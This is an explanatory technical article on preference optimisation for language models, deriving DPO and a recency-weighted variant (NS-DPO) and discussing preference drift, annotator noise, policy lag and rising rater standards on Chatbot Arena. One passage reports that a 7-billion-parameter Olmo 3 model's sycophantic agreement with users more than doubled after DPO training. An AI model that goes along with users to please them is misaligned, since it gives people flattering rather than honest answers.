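# Weighting recent human feedback more heavily in preference optimisation

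## How preference optimisation treats old and new choices

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for training a language model on people's choices between its answers. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Training on many thousands of these choices makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer people prefer. Developers rely on it for qualities that can't be checked against a correct answer, such as tone or clarity. They may collect the choices over months or years, but the usual methods give a two-year-old choice the same weight as one from yesterday.

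Weighting recent feedback more heavily means giving each choice a weight that shrinks with its age, so that if people's preferences have changed, the trained model reflects their current preferences rather than an average over the whole period. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) built such a method for language models, non-stationary direct preference optimisation (NS-DPO), by adding a single parameter to a standard training formula.

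### Comparisons and scores

Each record in the data is a comparison, containing a prompt, two answers, the answer that a person preferred and, where the collector kept it, the date. In *Lecture 8* of his course on training models from human feedback, Nathan Lambert gives the example of two chatbots that each wrote a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Neither poem is correct or incorrect, so a reader can only say which is better. Anthropic's early work collected such judgements on an eight-point scale that made people favour one answer, while other interfaces allow a tie. According to Lambert, almost everyone reduces the result to one chosen and one rejected answer before training.

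A list of choices does not yet give a model anything to maximise. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952, turns choices into scores. It assumes that every answer has a score and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

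Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and the left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$. The logistic function $\sigma$ converts the gap between the two scores into this probability. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for $y_1$ gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

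### From choices to a trained model

The older route from comparisons to a trained model has two stages. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. They fitted a score function to the choices and trained the agent to earn a high score. With language models the procedure is much the same. Developers fit a reward model $r_\phi$, a neural network with adjustable numbers $\phi$, by making the following loss as small as possible:

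$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r_\phi(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

$N$ is the number of comparisons, $y_{w,i}$ is the preferred answer in comparison $i$ and $y_{l,i}$ the rejected one. A comparison adds little to the loss when the reward model puts the preferred answer well ahead, and a lot when it ranks the pair the wrong way round. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the language model $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable numbers $\theta$, produces answers and training pushes it towards those with high scores:

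$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over prompts and the model's own answers. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the language model before this stage. The KL divergence measures how much the two models' answer probabilities differ, and the positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for that difference.

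Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. The maximisation above has an exact solution for any score function $r$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

In words, the best model $\pi^*$ takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the score. $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to one. Solving this equation for the score gives

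$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute for a language model. But it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains the language model and no reward model, the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

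$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma(h_i), \qquad h_i = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,i} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,i} \mid x_i)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,i} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,i} \mid x_i)}$$

The quantity $h_i$ measures how much more training has raised the probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one, relative to the reference model. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert writes the whole DPO loss in four lines of code and recalls that DPO arrived when many groups were struggling to reproduce the two-stage procedure. He says DPO is now one of several interchangeable optimisers in a process with many rounds of feedback.

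### Where the date drops out

Neither loss includes the date of a comparison. The score $r(x,y)$ depends only on the prompt and the answer, so one score function has to fit comparisons from every date. The factor $1/N$ gives each comparison the same weight, regardless of its date.

Rafailov and colleagues start from a fixed set of comparisons that all come from one unchanging pattern of preference. If that assumption is true, equal weighting is the right choice, because a comparison from two years ago carries as much information as one from yesterday, and giving it less weight would waste data. Equal weighting becomes a problem only when preferences drift, meaning that people's choices between the same answers to the same prompt change over time. Standard methods cannot represent this change, and Son and colleagues point out that it shows up as noise in the labels. A disagreement between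 this year's choices and those of two years ago affects the loss in the same way as a disagreement between two careless annotators on the same afternoon.

Lambert thinks the assumption that preferences stay fixed is false because they routinely drift during and after labelling. He sees this as a problem for the practice of collecting a label once and training on it repeatedly. This is a lecturer's general claim, drawn from psychology and behavioural economics, and he gives no figure for how fast preferences between chatbot answers change.

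The DPO loss does treat comparisons unequally in one respect. It scales each comparison's gradient by $\sigma(-h_i)$, the probability that the current model assigns to the wrong choice. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting important because the language model could degenerate without it. A recent comparison that contradicts most of the data therefore gets more weight than an old one that agrees with it. But the weight depends on the model's error, not the comparison's age, and a small example shows that it cannot keep the old choices from outweighing a minority of new ones.

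### A worked example

Suppose that two years ago a developer collected 900 comparisons between answers A and B to one prompt, and 80% of them favoured A. This month the developer collects 100 more comparisons of the same two answers, and only 20% favour A. In the pooled data, A has 720 old choices and 20 new ones, or 740 out of 1,000. The Bradley–Terry model fits this 74% by scoring A about 1.05 points above B. Training settles at this gap because the 740 choices for A each push it wider with a strength of 0.26, while the 260 choices for B each push it narrower with a strength of 0.74, and the two totals are equal. The model therefore still favours A, even though 80% of this month's comparisons favour B.

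The 74% depends on how many comparisons the developer happened to collect in each period, so it doesn't measure people's preferences in either one. If the developer had collected 100 old comparisons and 900 new ones, with opinions in each period unchanged, the pooled figure would have been 26%.

Now let each old comparison count for 0.05 of a new one. The 900 old comparisons shrink to a total weight of 45, of which 36 favours A. Adding the new ones gives A a weight of 56 out of 145, or about 39%, and the verdict flips. Other weights give other results:

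| Weight of each old comparison | Weight in favour of A | Total weight | A's share | A's score minus B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 740 | 1,000 | 74% | +1.05 |
| 0.5 | 380 | 550 | 69% | +0.80 |
| 0.111 | 100 | 200 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.05 | 56 | 145 | 39% | −0.46 |
| 0 | 20 | 100 | 20% | −1.39 |

Halving the weight of the old data barely changes the result, because there is so much old data. The fitted preference turns against A only when an old comparison counts for less than a ninth of a new one. Even when old comparisons have a weight of 0.05, the fitted share for A is still almost twice the 20% of the time that people now choose it.

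The flip matters more for the trained model than the percentages suggest, because DPO can turn a moderate majority in the data into a near-certain choice. Suppose the reference model gave A and B equal probability and $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Son and colleagues used in their language-model experiments. A model that exactly fitted the pooled comparisons, 74% of which favour A, would then produce A about 35,000 times as often as B. With the old comparisons weighted at 0.05, it would produce B about 100 times as often as A.

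### Recency weights and the discount factor

The number 0.05 in the example is a recency weight: a number that multiplies a comparison's share of the training loss and is larger for newer comparisons. Writing $w_i$ for the recency weight of comparison $i$, the DPO loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_w(\theta) = -\frac{\sum_i w_i \log \sigma(h_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

With all weights equal this is the ordinary loss again. The example had only two dates and could set its weight by hand. Data that arrive continuously need a rule, and a common one is exponential. It uses a discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 by which a comparison's weight is multiplied for each time step of age:

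$$w_i = \gamma^{a_i}$$

where $a_i$ is the age of comparison $i$ in time steps. With $\gamma = 0.95$ a comparison loses half its weight in about 13 or 14 steps and reaches 0.05 after about 58. If a step is a week, that is a little over a year; if a step is a day, it is two months. A discount factor therefore says nothing about how quickly old feedback fades until one knows the length of the step.

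Favouring new choices dates back at least to the Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues. They trained the reward function on only the last 3,000 comparisons, out of 5,500 in the runs with human raters, so that new ones would carry enough weight. Their concern was changes in the agent's play rather than in people's tastes. As the agent learned, its play looked less and less like the clips people had judged at the beginning. When they gathered comparisons only at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same volley endlessly.

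Their rule gave the older comparisons a weight of zero. That works in the last row of the table because 100 people judged the pair of answers in question. Real data sets spread their comparisons over many prompts, though, and the few new comparisons may not cover most of those prompts. Reducing the weight of old data also lowers the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted comparisons that would give the same statistical precision.

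The word "discounting" and the letter $\gamma$ have other uses in related work. In reinforcement learning, a discount factor shrinks the reward an agent will receive later, whatever the age of the data; Christiano and colleagues set one at 0.99 in the same Atari experiments. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the contribution of each token (a word or piece of a word) by $\gamma^t$, where $t$ is its position in the answer, so the opening words count most regardless of when the comparison was made. *Overcoming State Inertia* (Liao, 2025) gives more weight to the latest turns within one conversation, so a user who mentions a stomach ache does not get advice based on the love of spicy food they declared ten turns earlier.

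### Two questions

Whether a developer should weight recent comparisons more heavily depends partly on whether old comparisons predict present preferences. A developer can test this by fitting a model to old comparisons and checking its predictions against new ones. The answer may differ from one kind of prompt to another.

The other question is whether present preferences are the ones to serve. No test on held-out comparisons can answer that, because the test measures success by the newest choices. Son and colleagues stipulate that the preferences people hold at the current time step matter most. In the example, that means favouring the newer 100 over the older 900. The figures alone do not show whether the newer group had learned something about answer A, grown tired of it, or been persuaded against it.

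## Why old feedback may no longer hold

In the example of the 1,000 comparisons, 80% of the older choices favoured answer A and 80% of the newer ones favoured answer B. Giving the newer ones more weight makes sense if people changed their minds about A, but a developer who sees only the two percentages can't know that they did. Old feedback can mislead, or seem to, for any of five reasons:

- People's preferences changed.
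- Different people judged the answers, or the same people worked from new instructions.
- People came to expect more of an acceptable answer.
- The model no longer writes answers like the ones people compared.
- Nothing changed, and people's choices are noisy.

Discounting feedback by age is appropriate when preferences have changed. In the other cases, it is at best a rough substitute for a better remedy, and it sometimes throws away good data.

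### People's preferences changed

Suppose readers once liked long answers with many headings and now, after a year of them, prefer two plain paragraphs. Their old choices were honest and careful, but no longer reflect their taste. Weighting recent feedback more heavily is appropriate in this case, because the newest comparisons are the best evidence of what these readers want now.

Old choices lose their value at different rates depending on the question. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, researchers asked frail older people three times over 24 weeks how important six goals of care were to them. The importance of comfort stayed stable for 86% of the patients, but the importance of extending life stayed stable for only 61%. A chatbot's users may likewise change their views on tone more than their views on accuracy. If so, a single discount factor for all prompts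 would reduce the weight of some comparisons too quickly and others too slowly.

Opinions can also shift and then shift back. Bringedal and Isaksson Rø (2024), in *How stable are moral judgements?*, surveyed Norwegian doctors in 2008, 2014 and 2021 on whether a patient's lifestyle should affect priority for treatment. The share who agreed that it should was 17% in 2008, substantially higher in 2014, and 14% in 2021. The 2008 survey would therefore have been a better guide to the 2021 answers than the 2014 survey, even though a recency weight would favour the 2014 one.

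One user's tastes may also change while everyone else's stay the same, or the assistant may have helped cause the change. A discount factor shared across all users handles neither case.

### Different people or new instructions

The Norwegian figures may not show any doctor changing their mind. Men, younger doctors and hospital doctors were more likely to agree that lifestyle should matter, so a sample with more of them would show more agreement overall even if nobody's view had changed. The 2014 questionnaire was also the only one with example cases about priority, which may have affected the answers.

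The same thing can happen with preference data. Perhaps the developer bought the older 900 comparisons from professional annotators, most of whom like A, and collected the newer 100 from volunteers, most of whom like B. The remedy is to record who made each choice and weight each group by its share among the people the model will serve. If half the model's users resemble each group, each group should carry half the total weight. One professional's choice then counts a ninth as much as one volunteer's, and A and B tie. The same weight appeared in the earlier table, but here it doesn't depend on age. If next month's batch came from the professionals again, a weight based on age would push the model back towards A even though nobody's opinion had changed.

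New instructions cause a different problem. If a developer told annotators last year to reward thorough answers and tells them this year to penalise padding, the old labels correctly follow instructions that no longer apply. Changing the weight of those labels does not make them match the new instructions. The developer can ask annotators to judge the old pairs again, or drop the pairs whose preferred response would change under the new instructions.

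### People came to expect more

People can become harder to please without changing their minds about which of two answers is better. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found this on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the left answer, the right answer, "tie" or "both are bad".

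LMSYS, the research organisation that ran the site, published a log of the votes. Chen and colleagues used the 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in which both models had a fixed version. These models included dated releases such as gpt-4-0314, which the vendor publishes as unchanging, and models with publicly downloadable weights. The researchers left out names such as gemini-pro, which a vendor can reassign to a newer model.

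They think of each voter as having a threshold $r$, the quality an answer must reach before the voter accepts it. If $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the qualities of the two answers as the voter sees them, then

$$\text{the vote is "both are bad" when } \max(q_A, q_B) < r$$

A higher threshold produces more of these votes even if the answers are as good as before, but it doesn't by itself change which answer the voter prefers. To look for such a rise, the researchers compared each pair of models only with the same pair at other dates, which removes the effect of better models joining the site. The table gives the average monthly change in percentage points.

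| Outcome for the same pair of models | Average | Change per month, whole period | Change per month, 2024 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" | 17.1% | +1.71 | +1.91 |
| One answer wins | 63.9% | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Tie | 19.0% | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger model's share of decisive votes | 66.7% | +0.13 | 0.00 |

During 2024, the share of votes rejecting both answers rose by about 14 percentage points over seven months. Among "decisive" votes, those for one of the two answers, the "stronger" model won as often at the end as at the beginning. The stronger model is the one with the higher Bradley–Terry rating over the whole period. The margin of error allows for a change of about two percentage points either way over the seven months.

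The rise is also visible without a statistical model. Fourteen pairs received at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, and "both are bad" became more common in all fourteen, rising from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

#### Did the voters change?

The share of "both are bad" votes rose even when each voter was compared with their own earlier votes, so the arrival of more critical voters can't explain the whole rise. Among 24,508 voter identifiers active for at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month. In the few cases where the same identifier judged the same pair of models more than a month apart, it rose by 2.30 points, with a wide margin of error. Newcomers also arrived with higher standards. For each month later that a person arrived, the chance that their first recorded vote on a given pair was "both are bad" was 1.25 points higher.

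Seeing a single good answer doesn't seem to cause this, since voters were no harsher right after seeing a strong model than after seeing a weak one. Chen and colleagues think that people's standards follow the general level of AI, which rose quickly in this period. A typical model on the site in August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, yet the overall share of "both are bad" votes went from 19.4% to 20.6%.

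The data have several weaknesses. The identifier comes from a network address, so it may cover more than one person. People may have learned to ask harder questions, which is hard to check because the log contains no prompts or answers. Controlling for language, topic and difficulty barely changed the result, and the rise on easy English prompts was still 1.30 points a month, but these controls cover only what LMSYS recorded. The votes also don't show whether people raised their threshold or began reading more closely, since either change would lead them to reject more answers.

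The models themselves may have changed somewhat, because vendors and hosts can alter a fixed model's hidden instructions or its limit on answer length. Only 8 of the 40 models that Chen and colleagues checked kept a stable answer length by their strict rule, and on pairs of those models the rise was 1.16 points a month. Some of the other strict checks also gave about one point, so the true rise may be nearer one point a month than two. The estimated rise was positive in all 28 versions of the analysis. It is unknown whether the rise continued after August 2024.

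#### Re-anchoring ratings

Suppose a developer keeps an assistant unchanged, and users reject 18% of its answers in January and 27% in June. If rejections of a set of old, unchanged models also rose by nine points over those months, the whole increase comes from a change in users' standards, even though the assistant seems to have got worse.

Correcting a rating in this way is called re-anchoring. Chen and colleagues tested it on eighteen models that had many votes. For each model, they estimated the monthly rise in "both are bad" votes from pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that rise from the model's own results. Before the correction, seventeen models seemed to be getting significantly worse, and the average decline across all eighteen was 1.40 points a month. After the correction, the average was 0.19. The correction worked because the rise was similar for every model. It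 would fail for a model whose users had changed differently from other models' users.

A developer may not want to remove the rise altogether. If users now need better answers, a current measure of satisfaction should reflect that, so Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the raw figure next to the corrected one.

Pairwise choices don't need this correction, and the Bradley–Terry model shows why. If stricter readers take $c$ points off every answer, the gap between two answers to the same prompt stays the same:

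$$\big(r(x,y_1) - c\big) - \big(r(x,y_2) - c\big) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

Ratings become misleading when people's standards change. A thumbs-up or a score out of ten from 2023 reflects a more lenient standard than the same mark from 2024. Developers who turn ratings into comparisons can carry this problem into their pairwise data. If an old answer got 8 out of 10 and an equally good new one got 7, pairing them produces a false preference for the old answer. Recency weights can't fix that comparison because its label is wrong. Developers can instead correct the scores before pairing answers, or pair only answers that people rated in the same period.

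The Arena results showed no trend over seven months of 2024 and more than half a million decisive votes, which gives little support to the idea that people's choices between AI answers change quickly. But this is an average over many kinds of prompt, so opposite changes could have cancelled out. For example, voters could have come to prefer brevity in one kind of answer and detail in another.

### The model no longer writes those answers

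A comparison can also become less useful even when its verdict is still correct. Suppose people once compared two clumsy summaries and rightly preferred the one that got the date right. If the current model no longer writes summaries like either of them, learning which was better does little to improve it. This is policy lag, the gap between the model whose answers people compared and the model now in training. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a "policy" is the model that chooses what to do. Christiano and colleagues met the same problem when their Atari agent improved beyond the behaviour in the clips people had judged.

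DPO is especially vulnerable to policy lag because it learns directly from the recorded answers, even if the model would never write them. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the loss can be computed on text that "looks nothing like" what the model now produces.

#### Llama 3's newest batches

Meta trained Llama 3 in six rounds, collecting more comparisons as it went. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the team trained the reward model on all the comparisons it had, but used mainly the newest batches for DPO.

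That split makes sense as a response to policy lag. A reward model has to score good and bad answers of every kind, so comparisons of old answers are still useful for training it. DPO needs examples close to what the current model writes, and the newest batches contain answers from the most recent models. If Meta had been worried that people's preferences had changed, it would have had the same reason to leave old comparisons out of the reward model's training data.

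The model's habits changed between rounds. In the early rounds, the team found too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies in its training data, which was mostly written by models, and made rules to clean them up. A model that has stopped apologising can learn little from an old comparison in which one answer was better only because it was less apologetic.

#### Weighting by the model's own probability

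Meta's rule uses the date to guess which answers resemble the current model's. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, measure the resemblance directly. Their method, weighted preference optimisation (WPO), gives each answer a weight that depends on how likely the current model is to write it, and multiplies the two weights in a comparison:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(x_i,y_{w,i})\, w(x_i,y_{l,i})\, \log \sigma(h_i)$$

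WPO is based on a thought experiment. If the current model wrote endless pairs of answers and the developer kept only those already judged in the old data, each pair would appear in the kept set in proportion to how often the model writes it. WPO gets the same effect by weighting the existing comparisons, without generating new answers.

The obvious weight is the probability of the whole answer, but for long texts this is far too small to use. If a model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of one half, the probability of the full answer is about $10^{-30}$. Zhou and colleagues therefore take an average over the tokens and compare it with what is normal for the model:

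$$\log w(x,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{p_t}{\bar{p}_t}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the recorded answer. The numerator, $p_t$, is the probability the model assigns to the token at position $t$, given the text before it. The denominator, $\bar{p}_t$, is the average probability of a token sampled from the model at that position, which equals the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible tokens. The weight is near 1 for an answer that resembles the model's own output, and lower for one whose tokens the model assigns low probability.

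Zhou and colleagues tested weighted preference optimisation (WPO) on about 63,000 comparisons of answers that other models had written. An automatic judge then compared the trained models' answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. After adjusting for answer length, a Mistral model won 24.4% of the time with WPO and 20.6% with ordinary direct preference optimisation (DPO). A Llama 3 model won 33.8% of the time with WPO and 28.2% with DPO.

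Fresh answers seem to help more than weighting. When the researchers mixed in new answers from the model itself, ordinary DPO reached 37.9% with Mistral and 44.2% with Llama 3. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since GPT-4 Turbo wrote some of the new answers, graded all of them, and was also the opponent in the test. With Mistral, training on the model's own answers alone did slightly worse than training on other models' answers, probably because Mistral's own were poor.

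Most of WPO's benefit came from the weight on the rejected answer. Using only that weight worked about as well as using both, while using only the weight on the preferred answer usually did worse than DPO. So a model seems to benefit most from learning to avoid mistakes it still makes.

#### Why this differs from weighting by date

All 1,000 comparisons in the example are between answers A and B, so WPO would give them equal weight and the result would still be 74% for A. WPO can't correct for a change of preference, and its derivation assumes that the data contain no conflicting verdicts on the same pair.

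Weighting by date has the opposite problem. It gives full weight to a comparison made yesterday between two answers from another company's model, no matter how much those answers differ from the current model's. It also discounts a two-year-old comparison even when the current model still writes answers like those and people still feel the same about them.

WPO's weight also only approximately corrects for policy lag. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that an exact correction weights each answer by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. If the old model wrote an answer 1% of the time and the current one would write it 2% of the time, the answer should count double. WPO leaves out the old model's probability, so a developer who wants the exact correction has to store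 that probability, or the old model, along with the comparison.

Another remedy is to generate new answers throughout training. In online DPO, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes it, the current model generates several answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a new comparison. This removes policy lag, but if the reward model was trained on outdated preferences, the new comparisons will reflect those preferences too.

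#### Training reports from 2025 and 2026

Some recent developers accept policy lag on purpose. The Allen Institute for AI used DPO mainly to improve reasoning in its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (2025) says the team paired answers of clearly different quality because it believed the gap between them matters more than how good either one is. In many pairs, a large Qwen3 model wrote the preferred answer and a very small one wrote the rejected answer. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) counts 125,000 such pairs in Olmo 3's DPO data, and another 125,000 that a GPT model judged.

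When a preference label depends only on which model wrote the answer, changes in people's taste can't affect it, so a recency weight has nothing to correct. Training on such labels can still make a model behave worse. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement, a tendency to go along with the user, more than doubled after DPO. Training only on pairs of answers from a large and a small model produced more sycophantic agreement than training only on pairs judged by GPT.

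*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) shows how a developer could easily blame old data for a problem with another cause. The team reused an Olmo 3 preference set, and DPO at first lowered their model's scores. The same recipe had not done this to an ordinary dense model, so the team turned off two mechanisms specific to their mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. DPO then improved the answers without harming reasoning.

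*Thomson* (2026) uses DPO on answers the current model didn't generate as a warm-up for reinforcement learning. This familiarises the model with research tools and the steps of a long investigation. A gap between the recorded answers and the model's own does less harm here because the model later trains on its own attempts.

### Nothing changed, and people's choices are noisy

People often give different answers to the same question. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked volunteers which of two fictional patients should get a kidney. They repeated the same six pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks, shuffling the layout so that people would be less likely to recognise them. In the larger of their two studies, with 52 people, participants made their usual choice at least 99% of the time on the three easy pairs, but only 86% to 88% of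 the time on the three controversial ones. Only five people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

Other studies give similar figures. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeatedly asked 404 people which of two patients should get a kidney. People departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked people about the same moral dilemmas three times, about a week apart, and between 8% and 20% switched sides. None of these people were judging chatbot answers, so the figures are only a rough guide to how noisy preference data are.

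A little random inconsistency can look like a large change in preferences. If someone makes their usual choice 86% of the time and varies at random, two of their judgments on the same pair will disagree 24% of the time ($2 \times 0.86 \times 0.14$). A developer who asks again after two years may therefore find a quarter of the labels reversed even if no one's preferences have changed.

Haste doesn't seem to be the main reason people change their answers. In the controversial cases, Boerstler and colleagues found that people took longer over the choices that went against their usual answer. People were least consistent when the two patients were nearly equal by their own standards. The Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern. If two scores differ by 1.8 points, the higher-scoring answer wins 86% of the time, and a smaller gap means more reversals.

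Averaging over more choices gives a better estimate, so noise of this kind is no reason to discount old comparisons. When people waver on a pair, it is better to ask several times and keep all the answers than to delete every such pair, because close calls show most clearly where a person draws the line. Careless clicks are more harmful because they pull every result towards 50%. For these, Keswani and colleagues point to training methods designed to tolerate wrong labels.

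### Asking the old questions again

A developer can tell noise from drift by showing the same people the same prompts and answers again. Asking twice within a week shows how often people disagree with themselves before their preferences have had much time to change. If they disagree with their earlier answers more often when asked again months later, that would suggest drift.

Suppose each person picks response A over response B 80% of the time. If their preferences don't change, 32% of their choices will differ between any two occasions, whether those are one week apart or two years apart. Half of those reversals will go from A to B and half from B to A. Now suppose that after two years they pick A only 20% of the time. Choices made a week apart will still differ 32% of the time, but 68% will differ from those made two years earlier, and nearly all of those two-year reversals will go from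 A to B.

A developer needs only 400 independent repeat judgments to measure a share near 80% to within about four percentage points. The original annotators should make these judgments where possible, using the original instructions. Adding a group of new annotators shows how much the results depend on who is asked. People who remember their earlier choice will seem more consistent than they are, so it helps to swap the order of the two answers and mix the repeated comparisons with new ones.

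Comparing models fitted to old and new data is a less reliable test. When Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session of one person's choices, the models agreed on about 80% of all possible cases. When they did the same with an artificial judge that followed fixed rules, the models agreed on only about 88%. So more than half of the person's apparent change came from fitting models to so few choices.

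Asking people the same questions again can show that their preferences changed, but not why. In a study by Keswani and colleagues, some participants based their later choices on fewer facts about the patients. They may have been tired or have worked out what mattered to them. Developers can't tell which from the choices alone, so if they need to know, they have to ask people for their reasons.

| Cause | Telltale sign | Remedy |
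|---|---|---|
| Preferences changed | The same people reverse old choices, mostly in one direction and more often than they do within a week | Give recent comparisons more weight |
| Different people or new instructions | The shift coincides with new annotators or guidelines, and the original annotators still choose as before under the old rules | Weight groups by their share of users; judge old pairs again under the new instructions |
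| People expect more | Ratings of unchanged answers fall together, while choices between them stay the same | Correct ratings against unchanged reference models; keep pairwise choices at full weight |
| Policy lag | People still agree with the old verdicts, but the current model is unlikely to write the answers | Collect comparisons of new answers, or weight old ones by the model's probability |
| Noise | Reversals are as common within a week as over two years, and go equally in both directions | Keep old comparisons at full weight; ask more than once and average |

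## Discounting older comparisons in the DPO loss

If the same people now reverse their old choices, mostly in one direction, a developer has a reason to weight the newer choices more heavily. NS-DPO does this by putting the exponential recency weight into the DPO loss. In a summary for general readers, Son and colleagues give the example of someone asking how good language models are at maths. The right answer was very different in 2020 and 2025, so training on comparisons from both years pushes a model towards conflicting answers. Even if people wanted an accurate answer in both years and only the facts changed, the old comparisons favour an answer that people would now reject.

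### Deriving the loss

The derivation follows the one for DPO, but starts from a score that depends on time. Call the present time step $T$, and let $t_i$ be the step at which somebody made comparison $i$. The training data cover steps 1 to $T-1$. The Bradley–Terry model then becomes

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, t) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1,t) - r(x,y_2,t)\big)$$

A dynamic Bradley–Terry model lets preferences change over time. Statisticians have used it for sports tournaments, since a team's strength also changes. It can represent 80% of people preferring answer A at one step and 20% at another without attributing the difference to careless labelling.

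A developer could try to fit a separate score function for every time step, but each would have only one step's comparisons to learn from. Son and colleagues need only the present one, $r(x,y,T)$. They fit it to all the past comparisons and count each comparison less the older it is:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i},T) - r(x_i,y_{l,i},T)\big)$$

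The exponent $T-t_i-1$ is the comparison's age. It is zero for the newest training step, $T-1$, so those comparisons keep their full weight.

This step is an approximation, because the person chose according to the scores at $t_i$ but the formula uses the scores at $T$. The two differ only if preferences have changed since $t_i$. In that case the comparison is misleading evidence, and the discount limits how much harm it does. The formula doesn't model how preferences change, so it can't project a trend forwards. If people like shorter answers a little more every month, the fitted score reflects a weighted average of preferences over recent months and lags behind current ones.

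The remaining steps are those of DPO, with the present score in place of the undated one. Son and colleagues assume that the mix of prompts and the reference model stay the same over time. Since $T$ is a single fixed moment, the score has the same form as before, where $\pi^*_T$ is the best model for present preferences:

$$r(x,y,T) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*_T(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z_T(x)$$

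In the weighted loss $Z_T(x)$ cancels again, which leaves the NS-DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NS}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1} \log \sigma(h_i)$$

The quantity $h_i$ is the same as in DPO. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the weights become equal and the method becomes ordinary DPO. Unlike the earlier general weighted loss, this sum isn't divided by the total weight, but that affects only the size of the training steps, not which model fits best. In code, the change adds one multiplication per comparison, provided the developer has kept the dates.

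The gradient shows how the age of a comparison interacts with the model's current error:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{NS}} = -\beta \sum_{i=1}^{N} \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\, \sigma(-h_i)\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,i} \mid x_i) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,i} \mid x_i)\big]$$

The term in brackets sets the direction of the update, towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. The recency weight multiplies DPO's own factor $\sigma(-h_i)$, which is the probability the model assigns to the wrong choice.

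An old comparison can still affect the model more than a new one. Suppose $\gamma = 0.95$ and a comparison is 50 steps old, so its weight is 0.077. If the model gives the recorded choice a probability of only 5%, the strength of the comparison's effect is $0.077 \times 0.95$, or 0.073. A new comparison that the model already predicts with 95% probability has a strength of only 0.05.

### Weights when γ is 0.95

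With $T = 101$ and training data from steps 1 to 100, the weights are:

| Age in steps | Time step | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 14 | 86 | 0.488 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.077 |

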